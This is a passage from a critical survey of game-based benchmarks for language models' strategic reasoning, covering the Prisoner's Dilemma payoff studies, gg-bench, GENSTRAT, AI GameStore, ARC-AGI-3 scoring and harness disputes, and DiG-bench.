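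Other experimenters change the payoffs in ways that should make no difference. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplies all the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs by the same positive number and reports that cooperation changes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which tells models how similar their opponent is to them, finds that cooperation stays steady when the payoffs vary. When the models in that study received only a ranking of the outcomes, they usually filled in standard Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and reasoned from those. Hiding the game's name may therefore not stop a model from recognising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the choices blue and yellow to prevent recognition, but the payoffs still reveal which game it is.

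### When cooperation is a preference

*Nicer Than Humans* (2024) treats play in the Prisoner's Dilemma as evidence of a model's norms and values as well as its reasoning. Suppose a model values each point the other player gets at a fraction *a* of its own. In the usual game, against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 4 + 4*a* and defecting is worth 6 + *a*, so the model prefers to cooperate if *a* is above 2/3. Against a defector, it prefers to cooperate if *a* is above 1/4. A model with *a* above 2/3 would therefore always cooperate without miscalculating. If the prompt told it to maximise its own points, as in the study by Georgousis and colleagues, its fault would be disobeying that instruction.

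Against the program that always defected, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 scored about 30 of a possible 32 points, so they cooperated in only about two of the 16 rounds. They cooperated with cooperators and stopped when the other side defected, which simple generosity doesn't explain. Either a norm of fairness or selfish planning in a game with no announced end would produce this behaviour. Models' written reasoning sometimes points to planning. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that consistently cooperative models often discussed retaliation. In one trace from a related game, Llama 4 Scout wrote that undercutting its partner might raise its immediate payoff but lower both players' payoffs in later rounds.

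Varying the payoff for defecting could distinguish a model that prefers to cooperate from one that misreads the payoff table. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes versions that pay 3 for mutual cooperation and 4, 5, 6 or 7 for defecting against a cooperator. To keep cooperating with a cooperator in a single round, a model would need to put a weight *a* on the other player's payoff of more than 1/3, 2/3, 1 or 4/3, respectively. A model with a steady concern for the other player should switch to defecting at some point as the payoff for it rises, while one that ignores the numbers would not. Repeated play would complicate the version that pays 7, because players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points per round, more than they get from mutual cooperation.

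Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, note recent findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. This would be progress if cooperation were merely a mistake, but then better calculation should also make models more alike. The 2026 comparison of cooperation and competition found that they converged only in competitive play, while their cooperation still differed by company and generation. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes similar differences between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic across more than 30,000 decisions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, giving Gemini models more reasoning effort had little effect on how much they cooperated. Training probably accounts for some of these differences, so a cooperation rate by itself is a poor measure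 of strategic reasoning.

Rock-Paper-Scissors avoids most of this problem because a player has no obvious reason to want the other to win. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) chose the game partly for that reason, and found that the models of the time failed to exploit most of the simple patterns it tried in the opponent's play. Exploiting a predictable opponent is good play even though it means departing from equilibrium. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, criticise evaluations that rely heavily on equilibrium as the standard. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for the step that fails, since a model may misjudge what its opponent will do, or judge correctly and then choose a move that doesn't fit.

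Altered payoff tables are also becoming training material. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on nine kinds of payoff table, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. It randomly either keeps all the payoffs in a table or multiplies them by −1, then shifts them by 100. The shift doesn't change the incentives, but multiplying by −1 can. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, it makes the payoffs −4 and −1 for cooperating and −6 and −2 for defecting, so cooperation becomes dominant. Because a model trained this way has already seen tables where defecting is the wrong choice, evaluators will need games that can vary in more ways than four payoffs allow, such as computer-generated card games with hidden information.

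## New games generated by programs

A program can generate thousands of games with different boards, cards and goals, so evaluators can switch to new ones whenever models may have been trained on the old ones. They still have to check that each game works, that skill affects the result, and that the opponents play well enough for a win to be meaningful.

### Rules written as logic

In general game playing, a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game when the match begins and must play without help from a programmer. The rules are written in the Game Description Language, which represents a position as a list of facts and uses rules to derive new facts from them. In noughts and crosses, for example, under one rule a player has a column if the same symbol fills all three of its cells. Other rules derive the legal moves and the next position. A fact is false in the next position unless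 a rule derives it, so the game needs a rule that keeps untouched pieces where they are.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave such rules to four language models. The 35 games included chess, draughts and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. The models only had to work out what the rules implied, not play well. The table shows how often their answers were completely correct.

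| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position after one given move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| Complete list of legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Position after five given moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Five legal moves of the model's choice and the resulting position | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

The models were better at applying a move than at listing every legal one. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct list in only 15% of positions, although most of the moves it listed were legal.

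Models made some errors because they assumed sensible rules that were missing from the game. The rules of Farmers, a trading game, accidentally left out what happens to a player's existing goods when the player buys a different kind, so as written, the old goods disappear. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked, but during the test the models played as if the missing rules existed. This is the same kind of mistake as playing the standard strategy in a rule-altered game.

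Other errors had little to do with reasoning. In Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 30% of the five-move positions right, while the weaker Flash model got all of them right. Świechowski and colleagues also gave partial credit, but Pro's score stayed at 30%, so each of its answers was either fully correct or scored zero. They report that Pro repeatedly misplaced brackets in this game, which probably explains most of the failures.

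The study also compared the results with 40 structural features of the games. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse when rules depended on other rules in long chains (a correlation of −0.53) and when there were many rules (−0.49). Flash also did worse when there were many rules (−0.60). With only 35 games, the difference between Pro's two correlations could easily be chance. The study shows that complicated games are harder for these models, but it doesn't show which kind of complication matters most to each.

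### Disguising the names

A model might predict how a rook moves from its knowledge of chess rather than from the rules it was given. Świechowski and colleagues therefore repeated the five-move task after replacing the names with numbered terms, unrelated everyday words such as "chair", or random strings.

| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
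| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Numbered terms | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Everyday words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

Their description of the decline as mild is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, but not for GPT-OSS, which lost at least three quarters of its correct answers under every disguise.

The decline doesn't prove that the models had been recalling particular games, because meaningful names also help a reader keep track of dozens of facts, and labels such as "term17" and "term71" are easy to confuse. If the names had helped mainly by prompting recall, scores should have fallen most in chess, the most familiar game in the set. With numbered terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 65% to 55% in chess and from 100% to 60% in the much less familiar Mummy Maze.

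### How gg-bench makes a game

*Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang et al., 2025) introduced gg-bench, which tests play as well as understanding of the rules. OpenAI's o1 wrote rulebooks for 1,000 two-player games, then wrote a program for each game and a description of what each numbered move means, at a cost of $1,162.

Verma and colleagues then trained an opponent for each game by self-play, over a million steps, with many random moves at first so that it would explore. Against a language model, the opponent simulated 100 continuations before each move. The language model received the rules, the current position and a list of valid moves, and played each game 30 times.

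| Model | Average share of games won |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, but the scores show how much it helped at the time to reason before each move. o1 came first in games it had written itself, but its lead over the other two reasoning models was within the margin of error.

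### Number Duel

In Number Duel, a game generated by o1, each player starts with the numbers from 1 to *N*. An attacker and a defender each choose one of their numbers, then reveal them at the same time. If the attacker's number is higher, the attacker captures the defender's number and keeps their own. The first player to capture all the opponent's numbers wins. In the rulebook's example, *N* is 5, the attacker plays 3 and the defender plays 2, so the defender loses the 2.

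At the start, an attacking 5 captures anything except another 5, and nothing can capture a defending 5. A single rule, the one for ties, can therefore decide whether the game ends or whether the second player has any chance. If a tie left both numbers in place, two players who always chose 5 would play forever. If the attacker won ties and the players took turns attacking, an attacking 5 would capture a number every time, and the player who attacked first would always finish first.

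The program numbers the moves from 0, so a model must answer 2 to play 3. A model that overlooks this will usually make a legal move, but not the one it selected, and a resulting loss will look like poor strategy.

### Which games the filters removed

Only 126 of the 1,000 games survived the filters:

- A keyword filter dropped games with enormous numbers of possible moves, such as many word games.
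- Verma and colleagues ran each program with random players and discarded those that crashed.
- They had GPT-4o mini play the rest, and removed games that ran past 100 moves or an hour and a half, or that produced errors too often.
- Finally, they compared opponents saved at four stages of training and kept a game only if one of them beat another more than 80% of the time.

The filters changed the mix of games as well as their quality. Number games rose from 20.3% of the collection to 36.7%, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%, probably because their rules for winning are harder to program. Verma and colleagues checked ten of the remaining games by hand and found that the programs followed the rules.

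The last filter was meant to show that a good player could beat the opponent, but it may also have passed games that involve no skill. The four saved opponents form six pairs, and each pair seems to have played only six matches. If every match were a coin toss, one side in a given pair would win at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The chance of this happening in at least one of the six pairs is 1 − 0.78^6, or about 77%, so most coin-toss games would have passed.

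At most about 18% of the 126 games could have been coin tosses. GPT-4o would have won about half its matches in such games, since it rarely lost because of invalid moves, but it won only 8.9% of its matches overall.

Verma and colleagues used the loser of the most one-sided pair as the language models' opponent. The winner of that pair, a small program with brief training, beat this opponent 91% of the time on average, far more often than o1 did. Because the opponent was weak, the low scores are stronger evidence of poor play, but a high score would be less impressive, since a model that won 90% of its games would only have matched the small program.

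### GENSTRAT's card games

In May 2026, *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) introduced a generator of two-player card games with betting and hidden cards. The generator doesn't need a language model to write its games. A revised and much larger version of the study (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes how it picks ready-made parts, such as dealing, peeking at a card, swapping cards or betting, and arranges them into phases. Each part comes with its own text, so the generator can assemble the rulebook at the same time. A single number, the seed, reproduces the whole game.

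Random players then play 2,000 test matches of each game. The generator rejects a game if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided matches or players almost never reach some of its phases. Shadarevian and colleagues tried 12,351 seeds, of which the generator accepted 2,000, and they chose 50 varied games for the benchmark.

The game with seed 4643 shows why knowledge of poker may not help. The deck has only eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits, and each player starts with three. At the showdown, players add up the values of their cards, with jacks worth 11, queens 12 and kings 13. But each king loses 3 points, so it is worth the same as a 10, and a pair of jacks gains 3. Two jacks and a 10 therefore score 35 and beat two kings and a queen, which score 32.

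Before the second round of betting, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Each player then draws one of the last two cards in the eight-card deck, so both can work out the opponent's entire hand by elimination. A player therefore learns nothing from the peek that they won't know anyway before their next decision. A player who reads ahead will see this, but one who considers each phase separately may risk a chip on the peek.

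### Profiles and jaggedness

The first version of GENSTRAT described games along six axes: state space, temporal depth, information sensitivity, opponent modelling, risk and brittleness. The revision used those only to select the 50 games and replaced them with five new ones, which it measures by simulating play without any language models:

- State space counts the different situations that players reach in random play, on a logarithmic scale.
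- Temporal contingency measures how far the better move depends on hidden cards and later play.
- Opponent dependence measures how far it depends on the opponent's strategy.
- Precision is the cost of choosing a neighbouring option, such as a slightly larger bet, instead of the best one.
- Information is what a player loses by ignoring its own cards.

The name of the second axis, temporal contingency, can mislead, because a game with nothing to plan can get the highest possible score. Shadarevian and colleagues give the example of a player who guesses the result of a hidden coin toss and wins or loses a chip. This game gets the highest score because neither guess is better on average and the right one depends entirely on the coin.

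The models played each deal twice, swapping seats, to reduce the effect of luck. Each model's strength is measured in chips per game, so a model rated 1 should win about one chip per game from a model rated 0. The capability profile shows how a model's strength changes along each axis.

Jaggedness measures sudden changes that the profile doesn't explain. For each game, Shadarevian and colleagues subtract the model's average strength from its strength in that game and divide by the typical size of the payoffs. They predict the result from the other 49 games, on the assumption that similar games should give similar results, and record the error of each prediction. Jaggedness is

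J = √(variance of the prediction errors − variance expected from luck),

or zero if luck explains all the variance. If the errors had a variance of 0.05 and luck accounted for 0.04 of it, J would be √0.01, or 0.1.

Llama 3.3 70B was the most jagged model, at 0.35, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The leading models added in April scored between 0.08 and 0.12. When Shadarevian and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with a curved trend and no sudden changes, it gave 0.11, so the leading models may hardly be jagged. The first version reported that GPT-5 and Claude were noticeably more erratic than Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the revision, the method can't reliably detect differences below about 0.1, and the gaps between these companies' models are smaller than that.

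### What the tournament found

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. The table shows the strength of eight of them in the easiest and hardest thirds of the games.

| Model | Easiest third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.03 | +1.29 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.21 | +1.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.25 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.29 | +0.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.28 | +0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.60 |
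| Qwen 3.5 | −0.15 | −1.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.32 | −3.68 |

Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Fable met only three to five of the other models, so their ratings are less certain than the rest.

The gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide in the eight hardest games as in all 50. Part of this increase was expected because Shadarevian and colleagues defined difficulty partly by which games separated the models. The gap was still wider in the hard games when they chose those games using either data from other games or temporal contingency alone. The hard games also have larger payoffs, and adjusting for this reduced the ratio to 1.35.

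Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy to compare them with perfect play. Most of the hardest games were too large to solve. The five leading models broke even, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. This is good evidence that the leading models avoid outright mistakes. It doesn't show that they play the equilibrium themselves, because other strategies can also break even against it, just as always playing rock breaks even against random play in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The strongest models tended to give the same answer every time where they should have varied it, but an opponent who exploited this by changing one decision at a time would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal.

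Astra lost chips in one small game by applying the theory. It worked out that a player holding a jack should bluff 9 times in 13, and bluffed against Llama, but Llama called every time and each bluff lost six chips. Models had no memory of earlier deals, so Astra could not learn to stop bluffing. In a separate experiment, models earned about 0.7 chips more per game against programmed opponents when the rulebook included the opponent's program.

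Errors in the rulebooks had little effect on the models' ranking. An audit found that 34 of the 50 rulebooks left out or misstated some detail, such as when the game deducts a hidden cost. However, both players read the same text and played both seats, and repeating matches with corrected rules moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

### Popular games in AI GameStore

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, sampled popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and filtered out those that needed more than a few minutes or specialist knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote simplified versions of 100 games. The researchers played each one and asked for corrections until it worked, which took about half an hour per game.

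One study compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes. Because the models were too slow for live play, the harness paused the game every second while the model chose its next actions. Models could also keep notes. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median.

That figure depends heavily on how Ying and colleagues averaged the results. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, and they raised every score below 1% to 1%. Models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games and usually reached 10–30% of the human level in the others. A model that scored 25% in two thirds of the games and 1% in the rest would have a geometric mean of 25^(2/3) × 1^(1/3), or about 8.5%, and an ordinary average of 17%. With a minimum of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to about 4%. People were far ahead by any of these measures,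 but "8.5% of human performance" does not describe a typical game.

The games also test much more than strategic reasoning, since players have to read the screen, time their actions and work out some of the mechanics as they go. Tests with hidden rules examine that last skill more directly. Slow reactions don't seem to explain the gap, because models did about equally badly in games that needed little timing.

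### How new is a new game?

A language model that writes games may reproduce ones from its training data. In a gg-bench game called Isolation, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, and no one may claim a square next to one already claimed. A player who cannot move loses. Mathematicians have studied essentially this game since the 1930s under the name Dawson's Chess. The first player can always win by claiming the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. A model that recognises the game or the mirroring strategy can therefore win as first player without searching through possible moves.

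Verma and colleagues checked the games' programs for copying and found them much less alike than known examples of plagiarised code. But that test compares the generated games only with one another, so it can't show whether o1 reinvented a published game. AI GameStore's games are deliberately based on existing ones. People who compared clips rated their mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, so a model that has read a guide to the original may have an advantage.

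GENSTRAT's games are less likely to match a published game exactly, though they all resemble poker. Shadarevian and colleagues found that a game's similarity to two well-known small poker games did not predict how closely its results followed the overall ranking. They also used the same generator to make six games of other kinds, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. The combined ranking of ten models on these games had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the betting games, so the ranking probably does not mainly reflect knowledge of poker. However, a developer could train a model on thousands of GENSTRAT's games, and games generated from new seeds would then be similar to those it had practised.

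A proposal in *Scientific American* sets a much higher standard, requiring a system to master any strategy game on the spot. Evaluators would have to choose a sample of games, since no finite test could cover them all, and decide what counts as mastery. People don't master chess on the spot, so a fairer standard would be the level that people reach in the same game after the same amount of practice. AI GameStore makes that kind of comparison, but its two-minute limit is too short for people to learn much about most strategy games.

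## Games whose rules the player must discover

A player may lose a hidden-rule game because it never discovers the rules or the goal, even if it could have planned well once told them. Two large sets of hidden-rule games appeared in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 uses coloured grids, and DiG-bench uses short strings of text. The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, and the September model scored 99.9% with software that preserved more of its memory.

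### Learning the rules by acting

In their paper on novel games, Ying and colleagues define a world model as a player's internal representation of an environment, including its objects, its rules and what causes what. They call the process of forming and revising such a model through play "world model induction". A player needs a model of the particular game, Ω₁, but also brings more general knowledge, Ω₂, such as the knowledge that keys usually move something. After seeing evidence *e*, the player should believe each combination of the two in proportion to

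P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × P(Ω₂).

The first factor is how well the model of this game predicts what the player saw. The second is how plausible that model is given the general knowledge, and the third is how much the player trusted the general knowledge beforehand.

Suppose a player presses the up key and a blue square moves up. Either the key moves the square, or the square moves up every turn whatever the player does. If experience with other games makes the first explanation four times as likely as the second, it is still four times as likely after the key press, because both explanations predict what happened. Pressing up again would teach the player nothing, but pressing left would show which explanation is right. Ying and colleagues call this "planning to learn", because the player chooses an action to gain information rather than to make immediate progress.

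One proposal is to use test games that are varied, easy enough for ordinary people to learn, and new enough that players can't reuse an old model of how a game works. Since novelty wears off as AI systems gain experience, the proposal also includes a process that keeps producing new games. It gives AutumnBench as an example of how to test what a player has learned. In AutumnBench, players first explore a small grid world with no goal. They must then predict hidden parts of a picture, notice when the world breaks its own rules, and plan.

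Ying and colleagues accept that a system might adapt without a structured world model. In 2025, the program StochasticGoose won a preview contest for ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 12.58%. It learned which actions were likely to change the picture, then tried many of them, relying on chance to reach a win.

### What the player of ARC-AGI-3 sees

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of 135 games, 25 of them public. The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so thinking slowly is no disadvantage. The instructions to language models begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to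 win" and otherwise cover only how to reply.

In LS20, one of the public games, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the rules the player has to discover: certain markers rotate the symbol or change its colour, the player can run out of energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial that replaces instructions, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also gave each game a four-character public name to avoid hinting at the rules.

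### Checks for solvability, novelty and luck

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw the game. 486 people tried 414 candidate games. They received a fee for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved.

The Foundation describes the result as humans solving 100% of the games. A game could qualify even if only two of its ten testers solved it, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Many games had six or more successful testers. The 100% figure is also partly a result of selection, since the Foundation sent games that too few people solved back to their developers.

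To check that the games differed from one another, the designers looked for a single program that could solve two of them and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, if two games each need a 200-line program, but one 200-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. This test compares ARC games only with each other, so it can't show that a game differs from published video games.

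The designers also tested the games with random players. In one check, a random player could not complete any level within 50,000 steps. In another, it could not complete any level after the tutorial within a million steps. Software mapped the positions a player could reach and estimated the chance that random play would complete a level, which could be no higher than 1 in 10,000. The chance for the first level of LS20 is 1 in 355, but the designers accept some luck in tutorials.

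These checks rule out winning by random play, but not by every mindless method. A random player choosing among seven actions has about one chance in 10^42 of picking a particular action 50 times in a row. A game that someone could win by holding down one key might therefore pass the million-step test.

### How the score works

For each level, the Foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline, *h*, by the number the agent took, *a*. It caps the ratio at 1.15 and squares it:

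level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the agent scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions, so the score depends on how many actions the agent takes in the game, not how much computation it uses.

Later levels carry more weight. In the Foundation's five-level example, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An agent that completes only the first two levels, taking twice as many actions as the baseline in each, scores 25% × 3/15 = 5% for the game. The overall score is the average over all games.

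The human baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so the agent is compared with a typical successful player. The Foundation states that a level can earn up to 115%, although squaring 1.15 gives 132%. Either way, very efficient play on one level can make up for slower play on another, so an agent can score 100% for a game without matching the baseline on every level.

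An earlier version of the scoring rule used the second-best of ten players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating it. Under that version, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score at the March release, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the April revision, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50% and took the lead, while Gemini scored 0.40%.

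To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as people needed. An agent that completed every level just within this limit would score 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean that the first models failed most levels, not just that they played inefficiently.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

The table lists successive high scores on ARC Prize's standard setup.

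| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the March release (rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |

Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the scores for Opus 4.8 and Sol, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* gives the exact figure for Opus 5.

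ARC Prize attributed the jump in July to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's testers had not seen a model do before. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the games' format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, and nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

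Results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give this explanation some support. Opus 5 scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, but his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

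The Foundation had already seen signs of such training in earlier ARC tests, where the player infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. Gemini 3 Deep Think received those grids as numbers with no mention of colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the standard ARC colour scheme. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which protects against memorised solutions but less so against practice on thousands of similar games.

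### Two harnesses, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read. It also uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

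At the March release, the Foundation opposed using harnesses for official scores. It had hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of TR87, but left it at 0% on BP35. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses help with some games but don't make a model better at unfamiliar games in general.

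OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), which was that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol scored 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is almost five times the official 7.8%, but OpenAI reports a tripling in its title, so it may have used a different baseline or set of games.

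François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that harnesses built for the test are still not allowed. He accepts general settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and testers report the settings and the cost. He admits that companies using different settings may not be competing on equal terms.

ARC Prize then ran Astra both ways. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives further details:

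| Harness and reasoning setting | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter, high | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter, none | 96.7% | not given |

When both harnesses solved the same game at the same reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. With reasoning off, there should be little reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of earlier turns.

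A player discovering rules has to remember what it has tried. If a model leaves something out of its notes, it may have to rediscover it, and the extra actions lower its score. People keep their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter gives a model conditions closer to theirs. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models because it treats them all alike. Early reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but on the same harness Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) still gave Astra's results as 62.7% and 99.9%.

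### Eight games and one repeated action

Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, questions whether the public ARC-AGI-3 games require exploration. In May, he reported that all his earlier methods, including two small language models, had failed on eight of the 25 games. His agents had only 50 to 80 actions per game. When he raised the limit, he recorded a win in each of the eight by repeating a single action 50 to 200 times. For example, pressing one key 50 times won TU93, and clicking the same spot 52 times won SC25.

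Liew concludes that the games had looked hard only because the action budget was too small. A small budget can certainly make an easy game look hard, but there are several reasons to doubt that these wins were genuine:

- The software that ran the games had a fault. If a player clicked without giving coordinates, the program crashed and reported a win. Liew found this in 18 of the 25 games and states that his agent's results did not depend on it.
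- He reports that a single blind action wins ten of the games, but his random player won none of the 25 in 200 actions each.
- He counts FT09 as solved in one action, although every game has at least six levels. He may have counted one level as the whole game, or the software may have reported a false win.
- People needed between 350 and 1,843 actions to complete each of the eight hard games. Three of them supposedly fell after 128, 129 and 130 repetitions. Such similar numbers might come from a limit on moves or lives, not from three separate solutions.

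Nobody appears to have confirmed the result independently. Even if it is correct, it doesn't affect the official scores, which come from private games. The Foundation treats the public games only as a demonstration and has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions. But if Liew is right, the designers should also have tested simple repetition, because their random players would almost never have tried it.

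### DiG-bench and its sandbox

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, August 2026) contains 70 games in which the player sees a short string of characters, often just one line, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. Each game has between one and 16 levels, with limited steps and lives. In one game, Knaves tell the truth when Knights outnumber them. In another, lilies grow only on the graves of roses.

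Many of the games have a creative mode, where players can experiment without using up the level's steps. By the third level of the game P-21, a player has learned that using the character n builds a bridge over a barrier. This level's barrier is three characters wide, and the bridge is too short. In creative mode, the player finds that standing on the character ~ triples the effect of n. By then the level can no longer be won, so the player lets the steps run out and starts it again. This time the player carries the ~ to the barrier, stands on it, builds a bridge three times as long and crosses to the goal.

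DiG-bench doesn't penalise extra steps within the limit, because Battleday and colleagues want players to experiment. ARC-AGI-3 lowers the score for every experiment beyond the human baseline. A player who tests a rule thoroughly before acting on it could therefore do well on DiG-bench and poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

At least one person beat each game on their first attempt. The players came partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some played for more than an hour. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. Since different people beat different games, a fairer comparison with the human total counts every game that any model won. By that count, the models won 57 of the 70 games, including 9 of the 20 in the two hardest of the seven tiers. Most models played each game only once, so a difference of a few games between two models could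 be luck.

### The same games with the rules supplied

A model may lose a hidden-rule game because it failed to discover the rules, discovered them but planned badly, or forgot earlier events. To find out which problem mattered most, Battleday and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro play again under otherwise the same conditions, but gave it a short description of how the game worked and how to win. The description included no strategies or sequences of moves.

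Gemini won 69 of the 70 games when it had the rules, compared with 18 when it had to discover them. In the remaining game, it completed seven of the eight levels with the rules and two without them.

The comparison separates discovery from planning because Gemini still had to choose every move. The description would not have helped much if Gemini had been unable to plan far enough ahead or keep track of a long game. With the description, Gemini also nearly stopped using creative mode, as we would expect if it had been using that mode to look for the rules. On levels that both people and Gemini beat without being told the rules, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini averaged 46.

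The result also limits what DiG-bench can show about strategic reasoning. Gemini won nearly every game once it had the rules, so the games require little planning that it can't already do. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether it could plan in a much harder game. Battleday and colleagues tested only one model with the rules provided, and a weaker one might fail even then.

A similar comparison for ARC-AGI-3 would show how far models' early low scores reflected difficulty discovering the rules. In a related test, Battleday and colleagues wrote text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini completed every level and took 29 steps per level on average, compared with 47 for people, although the medians were almost equal. The same model had scored 0.40% on the official ARC-AGI-3 games, so difficulty reading the grid and reasoning about space may have caused much of that low score.

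The five text versions don't settle whether perception holds models back, because some of the original puzzles were spatial and had no exact equivalent in text. The public originals are also easier than the private games used for the official score. The Foundation argues that perception isn't the obstacle, since Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the Duke harness on a game where it had scored 0%. But the harness let the model run Python code on the grids it had seen, so the result doesn't show that the model could read them unaided.

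### Harnesses on the hardest games

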